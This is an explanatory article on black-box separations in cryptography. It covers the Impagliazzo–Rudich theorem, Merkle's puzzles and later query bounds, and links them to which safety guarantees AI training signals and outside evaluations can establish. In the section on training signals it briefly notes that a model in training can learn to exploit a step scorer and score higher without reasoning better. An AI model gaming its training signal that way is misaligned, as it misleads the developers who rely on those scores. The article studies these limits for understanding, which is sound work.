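# Black-box separations and the limits of AI oversight: from the Impagliazzo–Rudich theorem to training signals

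## One-way functions, oracles and training signals

A black-box separation is a proof that one tool cannot yield another by any method that queries the first tool without looking inside it. The technique comes from cryptography. Impagliazzo and Rudich (1990) used it in *Limits on the Provable Consequences of One-way Permutations* to show that no such method leads from a one-way function to secret-key agreement (both defined below). Cryptographers usually prove that a task is possible under some assumption. Impagliazzo and Rudich instead asked which assumptions are too weak to support such a proof.

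The same question applies to artificial intelligence, where developers train models on some kind of feedback and want safety guarantees: which guarantees can no procedure build from a given kind of feedback? A guarantee here means a safety property together with an error rate and the inputs it covers, for example that a model gives dangerous instructions on fewer than one in a million requests of a stated type. No published theorem appears to carry the whole Impagliazzo–Rudich framework over to this setting. The nearest results treat human judgement as something an algorithm can query, convert one kind of feedback into another, or test a model by its answers. They all draw on a few ideas from complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem needs.

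### Easy problems, hard problems and one-way functions

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if the number of steps it takes on an input of length n stays below some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. Schoolbook multiplication of two n-digit numbers, for example, takes roughly n² steps. Trying every string of n bits takes 2ⁿ steps, which eventually outgrows any fixed power of n. Theorists use "polynomial time" as a crude stand-in for "feasible", since an algorithm that takes n¹⁰⁰ steps runs in polynomial time but is not feasible in practice.

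P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time. NP is the class of problems for which an algorithm can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), illustrates the difference with a search for 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking a proposed group means looking up 44,850 pairs, which a computer does almost instantly. Nobody knows a way to find the group that is much faster than trying all groups of that size. In the formal version, the size of the group is part of the input. Whether P equals NP is still unknown. Fortnow believes that they differ but does not expect to live to see a proof, because it would have to show that every efficient algorithm fails, including every possible setting of a neural network's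 weights.

A one-way function is easy to compute and hard to invert on random inputs. The usual candidate is multiplication of two large primes. Multiplying 61 by 53 to get 3,233 is quick, but factoring 3,233 takes longer, and the gap widens quickly as the primes grow. Formally, an inverter is given f(x) for a random input x of length n, and it succeeds if it finds any input that f maps to f(x), not necessarily x itself. The function is one-way if every randomised polynomial-time inverter succeeds with a probability that falls below 1/nᶜ for every constant c once n is large enough. The definition uses random inputs because cryptography needs problems that are hard on typical inputs, and a problem that is hard in its worst cases can still be easy on typical ones. A one-way permutation is a one-way function that also pairs inputs and outputs of each length one to one.

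Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist. They cannot exist if P = NP, because anyone can check a guessed input by computing the function on it, and P = NP would make whatever is easy to check easy to find. Even if P ≠ NP, one-way functions might not exist.

Key agreement is a protocol that lets two parties who share no secret, Alice and Bob, agree on one over a public channel while an eavesdropper, Eve, hears everything. In the Diffie–Hellman protocol, for example, Alice and Bob publicly choose the prime 23 and the base 5. Alice secretly picks 6 and announces 8, the remainder of 5⁶ on division by 23. Bob secretly picks 15 and announces 19, the remainder of 5¹⁵. Each raises the other's number to their own secret power and takes the remainder again, and both get 2, which is the shared key. With large enough numbers, Eve has no known quick way to compute the key from what she heard. The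 protocol works because raising to the power 6 and then 15 gives the same result as the reverse order, a structure that an arbitrary one-way function lacks.

These examples illustrate the definitions and do not certify any system. In December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms but said that the newer American post-quantum standards are unaffected.

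### What it means to build one tool from another

Cryptographers call tools like these primitives, and define each by what it must do and what counts as breaking it. Building one primitive from another takes a construction and a security proof. A login system is one of the simplest examples. In the construction, the computer picks a random string x as the user's password and stores only f(x), where f is a one-way function. When someone types a string, the computer applies f and compares the result with the stored value. For the security proof, suppose an attacker who has stolen the stored value can log in one time in ten. Each successful login requires a string that f maps to f(x), so the attacker inverts f one time in ten, which contradicts the assumption that f is one-way.

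The login system computes f and the proof runs the attacker, without using any details of how f or the attacker works internally. A construction and proof of this sort together form a black-box reduction. Cryptographers like black-box reductions because they work for every one-way function and against every attacker.

A surprising number of tools can be built from one-way permutations in this way. Impagliazzo and Rudich list pseudorandom generators (which stretch a short random string into a long one that looks random), private-key encryption, electronic signatures and a method for flipping a fair coin by telephone. Key agreement was not among them. Researchers could build it from trapdoor functions, which are one-way functions with a secret that makes inversion easy, but attempts to build it from plain one-way permutations kept failing.

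Such failures are weak evidence of impossibility, because each rules out only one of infinitely many constructions. A problem that has resisted proof for years can also be solved suddenly. In *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, the computer scientist Gasarch (2026) recalls thinking in January 2026 that a proof of the unique games conjecture, a central statement about how hard it is to find approximate solutions, was ten to twenty years away. OpenAI released a proof that October, in a batch of 722 AI-written manuscripts that settled 372 major open problems. Fortnow (2026) points out in *Open No More* that none of the results brings P versus NP closer to an answer, and that the AI solved under a tenth of the problems it was given. Its failure to solve the rest does not show that they are impossible.

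Key agreement poses a further, logical difficulty. Most cryptographers believe that one-way permutations exist and that secure key agreement is possible. If both beliefs are right, the statement "if one-way permutations exist, secure key agreement is possible" is true and can't be refuted. One can still hope to show that a certain style of argument will never prove it. To do that, Impagliazzo and Rudich needed a different world, in which one-way permutations exist but secure key agreement is impossible.

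### Comparing worlds with different oracles

Researchers build such worlds with an oracle, a function that anyone may query but nobody may inspect. An example is a sealed box that holds a list of strings and lights up when someone types in one of them. Baker, Gill and Solovay (1975), in *Relativizations of the P =? NP Question*, gave ordinary computing machines access to a box of this kind. A machine writes a string on a special tape and learns in one step whether the string is on the list. Baker, Gill and Solovay found that whether P equals NP for these machines depends on the box.

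In one world, P and NP are equal. The oracle there solves a problem to which every problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory reduces. NP adds to P the ability to guess correctly and check the guess. But a machine that guesses and consults this oracle still needs only polynomial memory in total, so the oracle could solve the machine's whole task without any guessing.

In another world they differ, and the proof is short. The question "does the list contain any string of length n?" is an NP question, because anyone who is shown such a string can confirm it with one query. We build the list so that every polynomial-time machine that tries to answer without being shown a string gets it wrong for some n. We take the machines one at a time, choosing n large enough that the current machine cannot query all 2ⁿ strings in the time it has. (With a limit of n² queries, n = 10 is enough, since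 the machine can query at most 100 of the 1,024 strings.) We run the machine and have the oracle reply "no" to every query of length n. If the machine answers yes, we put no string of length n on the list. If it answers no, we add one that it never queried. Either way, its answer is wrong. We use a much larger n for the next machine, so that later additions cannot change the replies that earlier machines received.

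The argument works by counting the machine's oracle queries, finding a point it did not query, and changing the oracle's answer there. It does not depend on how clever the machine is. Most black-box separations rely on some version of this technique.

A proof relativises if it remains valid when every party gets access to the same arbitrary oracle. No relativising proof can settle whether P equals NP, because it would have to hold in both oracle worlds, and P equals NP in the first but not in the second. Baker and his co-authors took this as further evidence that the question is difficult, and Fortnow reports in *The Role of Relativization in Complexity Theory* that essentially every technique known at the time relativised.

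An oracle result is about methods of proof, and it can mislead anyone who treats it as a prediction of what holds without the oracle. Fortnow and Michael Sipser built an oracle relative to which certain problems have no interactive proof, meaning a conversation in which a powerful, untrusted prover convinces a weak verifier. They conjectured that the same was true without the oracle. In 1989 Fortnow and three others proved that these problems do have interactive proofs, using algebraic techniques that do not relativise.

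For cryptography, the most useful box is a random oracle, whose answers are chosen uniformly at random and then fixed. It is like a huge book with an independent random string of n bits written next to every possible n-bit question. Asking twice gives the same answer, and no answer gives a hint about any other. Such a function is one-way without any unproved assumptions, because the only way to find an input with a given output is to try inputs. With 100-bit strings and a million queries, the chance of success is around one in 10²⁴, regardless of how much computation is done between queries. A random oracle is an ideal one-way function with no other useful structure, so one can ask what else is possible in a world that has it.

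### The feedback that trains an AI model

A training signal is the feedback a training procedure uses to adjust a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Suppose a model has to calculate 17 × 24 and show its working.

| Training signal | What the procedure receives | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Label | The correct answer | 408 |
| Outcome reward | One number for the final answer | 1 for 408, 0 for anything else |
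| Per-step (process) reward | One number for each step of the working | A score for 17 × 20 = 340, another for 17 × 4 = 68, another for the sum |
| Preference comparison | Which of two responses a judge prefers | The first response over the second |
| Written critique | Comments in words | "The second line is ten too low" |
| Human judgement | A person's verdict on whatever the procedure shows them | "Yes, this working is sound" |

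The rows overlap because people supply many of the labels, scores and comparisons, but they differ in how much information they convey. Asked for 17 × 24, the model might write 17 × 20 = 350 and 17 × 4 = 58, then add these to get 408. The two mistakes cancel, so the outcome reward is 1, the same as for correct working. On this problem, no procedure that receives only the outcome reward can distinguish the two responses. Over thousands of problems, such mistakes would rarely cancel, so the signal may still favour sound arithmetic on average. Whether a guarantee is possible therefore depends on which cases it has to cover.

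Per-step rewards catch the cancelling mistakes, but the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes them as harder to collect than outcome rewards and easier for a model to exploit if the designer specifies them badly. It describes outcome rewards as easy to obtain wherever an automatic checker exists. Per-step scores usually come from a second trained model. *VeriGate* (2026) notes that such a scorer can be biased, and that the model in training can learn to score higher without reasoning any better.

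Among training signals, comparisons carry the least information. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls them the "maximal compression" of what a judge could have put into words, because they reduce an entire opinion about two responses to a single number. They are nonetheless a standard way to train chatbots. OpenAI trained InstructGPT by fitting a reward model, which predicts human preferences, to people's rankings and then training the chatbot against the reward model's scores. Some later methods skip the reward model, and others replace the human annotator with an AI judge. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) recovers some of the lost information by training AI judges to write critiques that resemble human ones. This works better than rewarding judges only for naming the preferred response, which they can do for a bad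 reason when there are only two to choose from.

Human judgement fits the definition of an oracle rather well, because a training procedure can query a person and record the answers but has no source code for the person. Debate, a protocol in which two competing AI provers argue before a weaker judge, starts from this model of human judgement.

### Two senses of "black box"

Besides feedback, evidence about a model can come from examining it directly, and what an examiner can do depends on access. With output-only access, an examiner can query the model and see its answers, as any customer can. With weight access, the examiner can also read the model's parameters and its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to an answer. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) calls these black-box and white-box access, with a grey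 area between them for examiners who see some internal quantities. Most outside evaluations are currently black-box, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026).

This meaning of "black box" differs from the one in cryptography, where the phrase describes a proof. The code of a real one-way function is public, and Alice, Bob and Eve can all read it, but a black-box reduction makes no use of it. Other proofs do use the code. Impagliazzo and Rudich mention an identification scheme in which each person publishes f(x) as an identity and later proves knowledge of x without revealing it. That proof operates on the circuit that computes f, so the ability to query f would not be enough. In AI evaluation, the phrase describes the examiner's situation, in which the weights exist but someone else holds them. A developer who has all the weights can also test a model only by running it.

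How much a query-counting argument proves depends on whether one can read the model's weights. Suppose someone shows that no procedure can establish a certain guarantee with fewer than 2ⁿ queries. This is a real barrier for an outside examiner who sees only outputs, because the examiner can learn about the model only by querying it. For the developer, the result limits only methods that ignore the weights, and a method that reads them might succeed with fewer queries. Human judgement is closer to the examiner's case, because nobody has the weights of a human judge.

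## The Impagliazzo–Rudich theorem, step by step

A random oracle gives Alice and Bob some secrecy. Ralph Merkle worked out how in 1974, in a course project proposal that his instructor at Berkeley rejected. In his protocol, Eve has to work much harder than Alice and Bob, but not hard enough to meet the usual definition of security. Impagliazzo and Rudich proved that no protocol can meet that definition if its secrecy comes only from a random oracle. It remained open for another twenty years whether any such protocol could do better than Merkle's.

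### Merkle's puzzles

*Merkle's Key Agreement Protocol is Optimal* (Barak and Mahmoody, 2008) describes a simple version of the protocol. Suppose the oracle assigns a long random string to every number from 1 to 1,000,000. Alice picks 1,000 of these numbers at random, queries each one, and announces the answers but not the numbers. Bob does the same. Each of Alice's numbers has a 1-in-1,000 chance of being among Bob's, so on average they have one number in common. They find it by looking for an answer that appears on both lists. Both know which number produced that answer, and they use the number as their key.

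Eve can spot the repeated answer too, but it gives her no hint about which number produced it. She can only query one number after another until she gets that answer, which takes about half a million queries on average.

With 1,000 queries each, Alice and Bob have a 37% chance of having no number in common. If they make 10,000 queries each instead, they expect 100 common numbers, and the chance of having none is below one in 10⁴⁰.

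The name "puzzles" comes from the version that Merkle published in 1978. In it, Alice sends Bob 1,000 puzzles, each hiding a different secret and taking up to 1,000 queries to solve. Bob solves one at random and sends back a scrambled form of its secret. Alice can tell from this which puzzle he chose, but Eve can't, so she has to solve puzzles until she reaches the right one.

In general, if Alice and Bob make about n queries each, Eve needs about n². The gap widens as faster computers let Alice and Bob make more queries. If they make a million each, Eve needs around half a trillion. But n² is a polynomial, so the protocol doesn't meet the standard definition of security, which requires that no polynomial-time eavesdropper succeeds. The protocol also needs long messages, and this is hard to avoid. *On the Communication Complexity of Key-Agreement Protocols* (2021) proves that if each party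 queries a uniformly random set of n inputs, they must exchange on the order of n bits to make Eve need about n² queries.

### The theorem and its corollary

Eve hears the conversation and may query the oracle, but she has only polynomial time. Suppose Alice and Bob agree on a key with probability α. In the theorem, Eve breaks the protocol if she guesses the key with probability at least α divided by some polynomial in the key's length. Blind guessing is far less likely to succeed, since a random guess at a 100-bit key is right only about once in 10³⁰ attempts. Eve must also find the whole key, although a cryptographer would already worry if she learned one bit of it.

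Impagliazzo and Rudich proved the following: if P = NP, then Eve can break every key-agreement protocol in a world where everyone has access to a random permutation oracle. (To be precise, this holds with probability 1 over the choice of the permutation.)

The theorem assumes P = NP, even though most researchers believe P ≠ NP, because Alice and Bob can ignore the oracle and use Diffie–Hellman. If Diffie–Hellman is secure, it presumably remains secure alongside an unrelated random permutation, so the conclusion would probably be false without this assumption. Assuming P = NP leaves the oracle as the only source of difficulty, which lets us see what the oracle can do by itself.

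The theorem also implies that proving a key-agreement protocol secure whenever it uses a one-way permutation as a black box is at least as hard as proving P ≠ NP. A random permutation is one-way, so such a proof would show that the protocol is secure in the random-permutation world. By the theorem, P could not then equal NP.

The corollary does not need the condition. There is an oracle relative to which one-way permutations exist but secure key agreement does not. To build it, Impagliazzo and Rudich start with the kind of oracle that Baker, Gill and Solovay used to make P equal NP, and add a random permutation. They store one at the even-numbered addresses and the other at the odd-numbered ones. Every step of the theorem's proof still works with the extra oracle, so Eve can break every protocol there. Therefore, no relativising proof can derive key agreement from one-way permutations.

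### How Eve wins without an oracle

The attack is easier to follow without an oracle. In that setting, if P = NP, Eve can break any protocol by imitating Alice.

After the conversation ends, Eve considers every run of Alice that fits it. A run is a complete record of what Alice might have done, including her private coin flips. Eve picks one at random and outputs the key that Alice would have computed in it. In the Diffie–Hellman example above, Alice announced 8, and the only exponent from 1 to 22 that fits is 6. Eve's simulated Alice therefore raises Bob's 19 to the 6th power and gets the key, 2.

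Eve's key matches Bob's exactly as often as Alice's does, even when several runs fit and Eve picks a different one from Alice's. Given the conversation, Alice's real run is also a random choice among the runs that fit. Bob can't learn anything more about which one it was from his private coin flips, because everything that passed between him and Alice is in the conversation.

P = NP makes this fast. Eve can check whether a proposed run fits the conversation by replaying it, so if P = NP, she can also find a fitting run efficiently. She has to pick uniformly at random from all the fitting runs, not just find one, and a result of Jerrum, Valiant and Vazirani lets her do this efficiently when P = NP.

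### The attack with an oracle

A random oracle blocks this strategy. In Merkle's protocol, a run of Alice that fits the conversation must include 1,000 numbers whose oracle answers match her list. Eve would have to invert the oracle 1,000 times to find them. P = NP does not help her do this, because the oracle's answers are random and not the output of a computation she could analyse.

Impagliazzo and Rudich get around the problem by having Eve make up the oracle's answers. Her simulated Alice might query the number 17, and Eve pretends that the answer was the first string on Alice's list. That answer is almost certainly wrong, but the queries in the simulated run are still plausible guesses at what the real Alice asked, and Eve can put them to the real oracle.

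The attack is simplest for protocols in which the speaker in each round makes exactly one query before speaking. When Alice has spoken, Eve does the following:

1. She samples a random run of Alice, with made-up answers, that fits the conversation so far and all the real answers Eve has collected.
2. She asks the real oracle every query in that run and adds the answers to her collection.
3. She repeats these two steps roughly n log n times, where n is the number of rounds, and then waits for the next message.

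When Bob speaks, she samples runs of Bob instead. Her aim is to collect every query that Alice and Bob have both made.

Alice and Bob's advantage over Eve has to come from these shared queries, as it does in Merkle's protocol, where the shared number is the key. A query that only Alice makes is like a coin she flips in private, because its answer is random and unrelated to anything Bob has seen. If Alice and Bob had no queries in common, they would be more or less back in the world without an oracle, where Eve can imitate Alice.

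Impagliazzo and Rudich make the connection exact by adding a harmless last step to every protocol, in which Alice and Bob both query the oracle at the key. The key is now a shared query, so if Eve collects all the shared queries, she has the key. Her collection has polynomial size, so picking an entry at random is enough to break the protocol. She can do better by noting, in the last round, the final query of each run she samples and outputting the one that occurs in a majority of them. If Alice and Bob agree 95% of the time, she finds the key nearly 90% of the time.

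In each of n rounds, Eve samples about n log n runs with up to n queries each, for a total of about n³ log n queries. Converting an arbitrary protocol to the one-query-per-round form can square the number of rounds, so the general bound is about n⁶ log n queries.

### Why the attack works

*Limits on the Power of Zero-Knowledge Proofs in Cryptographic Constructions*, by Brakerski, Katz and colleagues, gives a short proof for protocols in which Alice and Bob always end up with the same key. *Classical Key Agreement with Near-Quadratic Quantum Security* (Bouaziz--Ermann, 2026) explains the proof plainly.

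Suppose Eve waits until the conversation is over, samples a run of Alice as described above, and gets the wrong key. Then the run must contain a query that Bob really made and that Eve has not yet asked. If it didn't, all the made-up answers would concern inputs that Bob never queried, so a single oracle could have given the simulated Alice her made-up answers and Bob his real ones. With that oracle, the simulated Alice and the real Bob would have had the same conversation but ended up with different keys, which can't happen in a protocol that always succeeds.

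So whenever a sample produces the wrong key, Eve learns at least one new query of Bob's by asking the queries in the sample. Bob made at most n queries, so at most n samples can produce the wrong key. Eve takes 2n + 1 samples and outputs the key that comes up most often. She makes at most n queries per sample, or about 2n² in total. If Alice and Bob make 1,000 queries each, Eve needs about two million, however many possible inputs the oracle has.

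An attack on these protocols can't do much better. *Key-Agreement with Perfect Completeness from Random Oracles* (Mazor, 2025) modifies Merkle's puzzles so that the parties always agree, and Eve still needs roughly n² queries.

Protocols that sometimes fail are much harder to analyse, although a simple argument seems at first to cover them too. Suppose Alice is about to make a query that Bob has already made with probability at least 1/(10n). Each run of Bob that Eve samples should then contain the query with about the same probability, so after 1,000 n log n samples, Eve has almost certainly seen it.

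But this argument assumes that Alice knows no more about Bob than Eve does, and Barak and Mahmoody give a simple example where a similar assumption fails. Alice picks her key at random from two options, a string of zeros and a string of ones. She queries the oracle at the key and announces the answer. Bob queries the string of ones. If he gets the answer that Alice announced, the key is the string of ones, and otherwise it is the string of zeros. In the second case, Alice and Bob both know the key because they have learned something from the *absence* of a shared query. To learn the key too, Eve has to query the string of ones herself, even though it is not a shared query.

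Impagliazzo and Rudich handled such cases with a kind of accounting argument, which *Merkle Puzzles are Optimal* (Barak and Mahmoody-Ghidary, 2009) explains roughly as follows. We fix Alice's real run and compare it with the runs of Bob that Eve considers possible. If Alice's run is compatible with most of them, Alice knows little about Bob that Eve doesn't, and the simple argument works. If it clashes with many of them, a random run of Bob is likely to contain one of Alice's queries that Eve has not asked. Eve discovers that query by asking it, which can happen at most n times because Alice makes at most n queries. So if Eve takes many more than n samples, the simple argument applies to most of them. But Eve has to take at least n samples of n queries each in every round, so this method can't get below n³ queries.

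### Asking only the likely queries

Impagliazzo and Rudich left open Merkle's question of whether his n² gap is the best possible, because their n⁶ attack did not rule out a much better protocol. Barak and Mahmoody point out that a protocol that takes 10⁹ operations to run and 10⁵⁴ to break would be secure enough for many purposes.

They closed the gap by making Eve more selective. In the original attack, she asks every query in every run she samples, including many that Alice and Bob almost certainly never made. In the new attack, she considers all pairs of runs of Alice and Bob that fit what she knows, assuming she has not missed a shared query so far. If a query appears in these runs with probability at least ε/n, where ε is a small constant such as 0.05, she asks it. She then updates the probabilities and looks for another. When no remaining query is that likely, she waits for the next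 message.

When Alice and Bob make 1,000 queries each in Merkle's protocol, this Eve's threshold is 0.05/1,000, or one in 20,000. If they choose from a million numbers, each number has a 1-in-1,000 chance of being one of Alice's. That is above the threshold, so Eve queries all of them if necessary. Alice and Bob could choose from a billion numbers instead, which would put each number below her threshold. But they would then have only a 1-in-1,000 chance of finding a number in common, so the protocol would almost never produce a secret key.

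To show that Eve rarely misses a shared query in any protocol, Barak and Mahmoody draw a graph. Each dot on the left stands for a run of Alice that is still possible, and each dot on the right stands for a possible run of Bob. A line joins a run of Alice to a run of Bob if they share no queries except those Eve has already asked. If every dot on the left were joined to every dot on the right, we would learn nothing about Bob's run from knowing Alice's.

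The graph is close to that. A run of Alice contains at most n queries. If it clashed with more than a fraction ε of Bob's runs, at least one of its queries would appear in more than a fraction ε/n of them, and Eve would already have asked it. This calculation gives more weight to runs with more lines. After correcting for this, every run is joined to at least a fraction 1 − 2ε of the runs opposite, or 90% if ε is 0.05. So Alice knows hardly more about Bob than Eve does, and Bob knows hardly more about Alice than Eve does. Each new query has a chance of at most 3ε/(2n) of being the first shared query that Eve misses. Alice and Bob make at most 2n queries between them, so the total chance of a miss is at most 3ε.

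Almost always, each query Eve asks has a probability of at least ε/(2n) of being one that Alice or Bob made. Together they made at most 2n queries, so Eve's expected number of queries is at most 2n ÷ (ε/(2n)) = 4n²/ε.

The full theorem allows Alice and Bob to make different numbers of queries, n_A and n_B. If they agree with probability ρ, Eve can find Bob's key with probability at least ρ − δ using at most 400·n_A·n_B/δ² queries, for any δ between 0 and ρ. This bound holds for any number of rounds, so Merkle's protocol is optimal up to a constant factor. But the constant is large. With 1,000 queries each and δ = 0.1, the bound is 40 billion queries, although Eve could break Merkle's protocol by trying all one million numbers. The theorem is useful because it limits how fast Eve's work grows. If Alice and Bob each make ten times as many queries, Eve never needs more than about a hundred times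 as many.

Barak and Mahmoody-Ghidary report a bug in the proof they had posted earlier and replace that proof with a quite different one. They also withdraw a claim that the n² bound holds for random permutations. They could show only n⁴ for permutations, because the known way of converting an attack on random functions into one on random permutations squares the number of queries. The n⁴ bound is enough to rule out security against polynomial-time eavesdroppers, but it leaves the exact gap for permutations unsettled. The attack has become a standard tool. *On the (Quantum) Communication Complexity of Secure MPC from a Random Oracle* (2026), for example, uses it as a core lemma to study how parties can compute a joint result without revealing their inputs.

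### Why the query bound needs no assumptions

In these attacks, Eve needs computing time to work out which runs fit what she knows, and queries to learn the oracle's real answers. Assuming P = NP reduces only the computing time. Eve makes up the oracle's answers when she simulates Alice, so she can sample a run without querying the real oracle, and if P = NP she can do this in polynomial time. Barak and Mahmoody's Eve has to estimate the probabilities of queries instead, which is also feasible if P = NP.

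If P ≠ NP, the sampling might take too long to be feasible, but Eve would still make the same number of queries. We can therefore drop the assumption that P = NP if we give Eve unlimited computing power and count only her queries. Whenever Alice and Bob each make n queries to a random function, some Eve finds the key almost as often as they agree on it, using a number of queries proportional to n². This holds whether or not any problem is hard to compute.

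For the same reason, the theorem does not undermine the protocols people use. In Diffie–Hellman, Alice and Bob make no oracle queries, and an Eve with unlimited computing power can break the protocol without any. Its security depends entirely on how long that would take her, which the query bound does not measure.

A random oracle's one-wayness also depends only on the number of queries. Inverting the oracle takes exponentially many queries, while finding a key that Alice and Bob agreed on using the oracle takes only polynomially many. The separation rests on this difference. The P = NP assumption, or the extra oracle in the corollary, then turns the difference in queries into a statement about polynomial-time attackers.

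### Which tools exist in this world

Impagliazzo and Rudich sorted a dozen cryptographic tools and tasks according to whether they are possible relative to the oracle in their corollary.

| Tool | What it does | Possible relative to this oracle? |
|---|---|---|
| One-way permutations | Are easy to compute and hard to invert | Yes |
| Signature schemes | Let anyone verify who wrote a message | Yes |
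| Pseudorandom generators | Stretch a short random string into a long one that looks random | Yes |
| Private-key encryption | Hides messages between people who already share a key | Yes |
| Coin flipping by telephone | Lets two people who distrust each other flip a fair coin | Yes |
| Bit commitment, strong sender | Seals a bit so that even a sender with unlimited computing power can't change it | Yes |
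| Bit commitment, strong receiver | Seals a bit so that even a receiver with unlimited computing power can't read it early | Yes |
| Collision-free functions | Make it hard to find two inputs with the same output | Yes |
| Key agreement | Gives two people a shared secret over a public channel | No |
| Oblivious transfer | Lets a receiver pick one of two messages without revealing which | No |
| Trapdoor functions | Are hard to invert except with a secret | No |
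| Voting schemes | Count votes while keeping each vote secret | No |

Many of the tools marked "yes" are possible because researchers had already built them from one-way permutations with proofs that relativise. Nobody knew how to build collision-free functions from an arbitrary one-way permutation, but they exist here because the permutation is completely random. Dropping the last bit of its output gives a function that maps exactly two inputs to each output, and finding two inputs that share an output is hard. Collision-free functions in turn make strong-receiver bit commitment possible.

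The last three tools are impossible in this world because each would be enough to build key agreement, again by a proof that relativises. For example, if trapdoor functions existed, key agreement would too, which contradicts the corollary.

The table therefore contains many separations at once. No relativising proof can show that the tools marked "yes", even all together, imply any tool marked "no". Roughly, the "yes" tools work for people who already share a secret or don't need one, while the "no" tools would let strangers create a shared secret in public.

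### Quantum computers

The theorem and the n² bound concern ordinary computers. A quantum computer can query an oracle on many inputs in superposition. Grover's search uses this to find one item among N with about √N queries. Against Merkle's protocol with a million numbers, a quantum Eve needs only about 1,000 queries, no more than Alice and Bob make.

Other protocols resist quantum attacks better. Bouaziz--Ermann constructed one in which Alice and Bob use ordinary computers and make about n queries, while a quantum Eve needs nearly n². This is almost the best possible, since a quantum Eve can also run Barak and Mahmoody's attack. The construction arose from failed attempts to find a faster quantum attack. ChatGPT found a counterexample to each attempt, then proposed the protocol when asked whether the obstacles suggested one. The strongest form of the protocol requires Alice and Bob to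 do a great deal of computation between queries. Against a practical version, Eve needs only about n^(4/3) queries.

Alice and Bob might also have quantum computers themselves. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Impossibility of Perfectly Complete Many-Round Key Agreement in the QROM*, proved that this does not save them if they send only ordinary messages and always agree on the key. If they make q quantum queries in total to a random oracle with yes-or-no answers, an Eve with unlimited computing power can find the key with on the order of q⁵ ordinary queries. GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra found the proof in a single conversation. (If Alice and Bob can send quantum messages as well, they can use quantum key distribution, which does not need an oracle.)

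The corresponding question for protocols that occasionally fail is still open. In *Towards the Impossibility of Imperfectly Complete Key Agreement in the QROM*, Kitagawa, Nishimaki and colleagues (2026) found attacks for several restricted cases, such as protocols with a fixed number of rounds in which only one party makes quantum queries. They explain that a general attack using only ordinary queries would require substantial progress on the open question of whether ordinary algorithms can approximate quantum ones on most random oracles without making vastly more queries.

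## What a black-box separation rules out and what it leaves open

Impagliazzo and Rudich used "black-box reducible" as shorthand for "provable in a way that relativises", without defining black-box reductions in detail. Later researchers needed finer distinctions, because a proof can treat the weaker tool as a black box and still use the attacker's code, or treat the attacker as a black box and use the tool's code. A separation may rule out one kind of proof and leave the other open.

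### The definition

Reingold, Trevisan and Vadhan, in *Notions of Reducibility between Cryptographic Primitives*, describe a primitive by specifying which functions have the right form and what counts as breaking one. For key agreement, the right form means that both parties end up with the same key. A function can have the right form without being secure.

Suppose we want to build a strong tool, such as key agreement, from a weak one, such as a one-way function. A fully black-box reduction consists of two randomised polynomial-time algorithms, G and S. We write Gᶠ for G with the ability to query f. The algorithms must meet two conditions:

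- For every function f that has the form of the weak tool, Gᶠ has the form of the strong tool.
- For every such f and every attacker A, if A breaks Gᶠ, then S breaks f by querying A and f.

We have to fix G and S before choosing f and A, and they must work for every f and every A, including functions that no computer could calculate and attackers with unlimited computing power. In the login system described earlier, G stores f(x). S gives the attacker the value to be inverted and returns whatever string the attacker types.

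A fully black-box reduction must work for every f and every A that breaks Gᶠ, so one counterexample rules it out. Let f be a random oracle and let A be the eavesdropper from the previous section, who has unlimited computing power but makes only polynomially many queries. A breaks Gᶠ, so S would have to invert f with A's help. But S and A together make too few queries to do that. Therefore, no fully black-box reduction can base key agreement on one-way functions, whether or not P equals NP.

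### Looser kinds of reduction

Most reductions in cryptography are fully black-box, but a valid proof can be much looser. Reingold and colleagues distinguish several kinds.

| Type of reduction | What it requires | Do oracle worlds exclude it for key agreement from one-way permutations? |
|---|---|---|
| Fully black-box | One G for every f, and one S that works by querying any attacker | Yes |
| Relativising | Relative to any oracle, if the weak tool exists, so does the strong one | Yes |
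| Semi-black-box | One G for every f. Attackers are efficient programs that may query f, and S may depend on the attacker's program | Yes |
| ∀∃ semi-black-box | The same, but G may be different for each f | Yes |
| Weakly black-box | One G for every f. Attackers are efficient programs that may not query f | No |
| Free | Any proof that the strong tool exists if the weak one does | No |

An oracle world directly excludes relativising reductions, and therefore fully black-box ones, since every fully black-box reduction relativises. Excluding semi-black-box reductions took more work, because in the world of Impagliazzo and Rudich's corollary, Eve queries both a one-way permutation f and an extra oracle that makes P equal NP. A semi-black-box reduction only has to handle attackers who query f alone. Without the extra oracle, Eve might not be efficient, so the original argument excluded these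 reductions only if P = NP.

Reingold and colleagues removed this condition by hiding the extra oracle inside f, a trick they credit to Daniel Simon. Their f takes an n-bit string r, an n-bit string x and one more bit. If r is all zeros, f leaves x unchanged and flips the last bit whenever the extra oracle answers 1 on x. Otherwise, f applies the original one-way permutation to x. An attacker can now query the extra oracle through f by setting r to all zeros. But only one input in 2ⁿ has this form, so f is still hard to invert on random inputs.

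The separation doesn't rule out weakly black-box reductions, because their attackers can't query f. This leaves two loopholes. If a secure key-agreement protocol exists, G can run that protocol and ignore f. If no efficiently computable function is one-way, G can use a protocol in which Alice openly sends Bob two random strings, x and r, and the key is a single bit computed from f(x) and r. Eve hears both strings but can't query f. If she could predict the key, she could compute f on many inputs, and since by assumption anything efficiently computable can be inverted, she could also invert f. So the protocol is secure whenever f is hard to invert.

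Nobody would use this protocol, because any real f is public code that Eve can run. But the two cases together mean that if one-way functions imply key agreement, a weakly black-box reduction can prove it (apart from a technicality about which key lengths are secure). To rule out weakly black-box reductions, one would have to show that one-way functions exist and that key agreement is impossible, and few cryptographers believe both.

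Reingold and colleagues conclude that the barrier in the earlier separations comes from security proofs that don't use the attacker's code. They argue that people had misread the separations as showing that a construction must use the weak tool's code to avoid the barrier, since a weakly black-box construction avoids it without using that code. This conclusion is a fair reading of the definitions, but it rests on an artificial protocol and gives little idea of how to write a useful proof.

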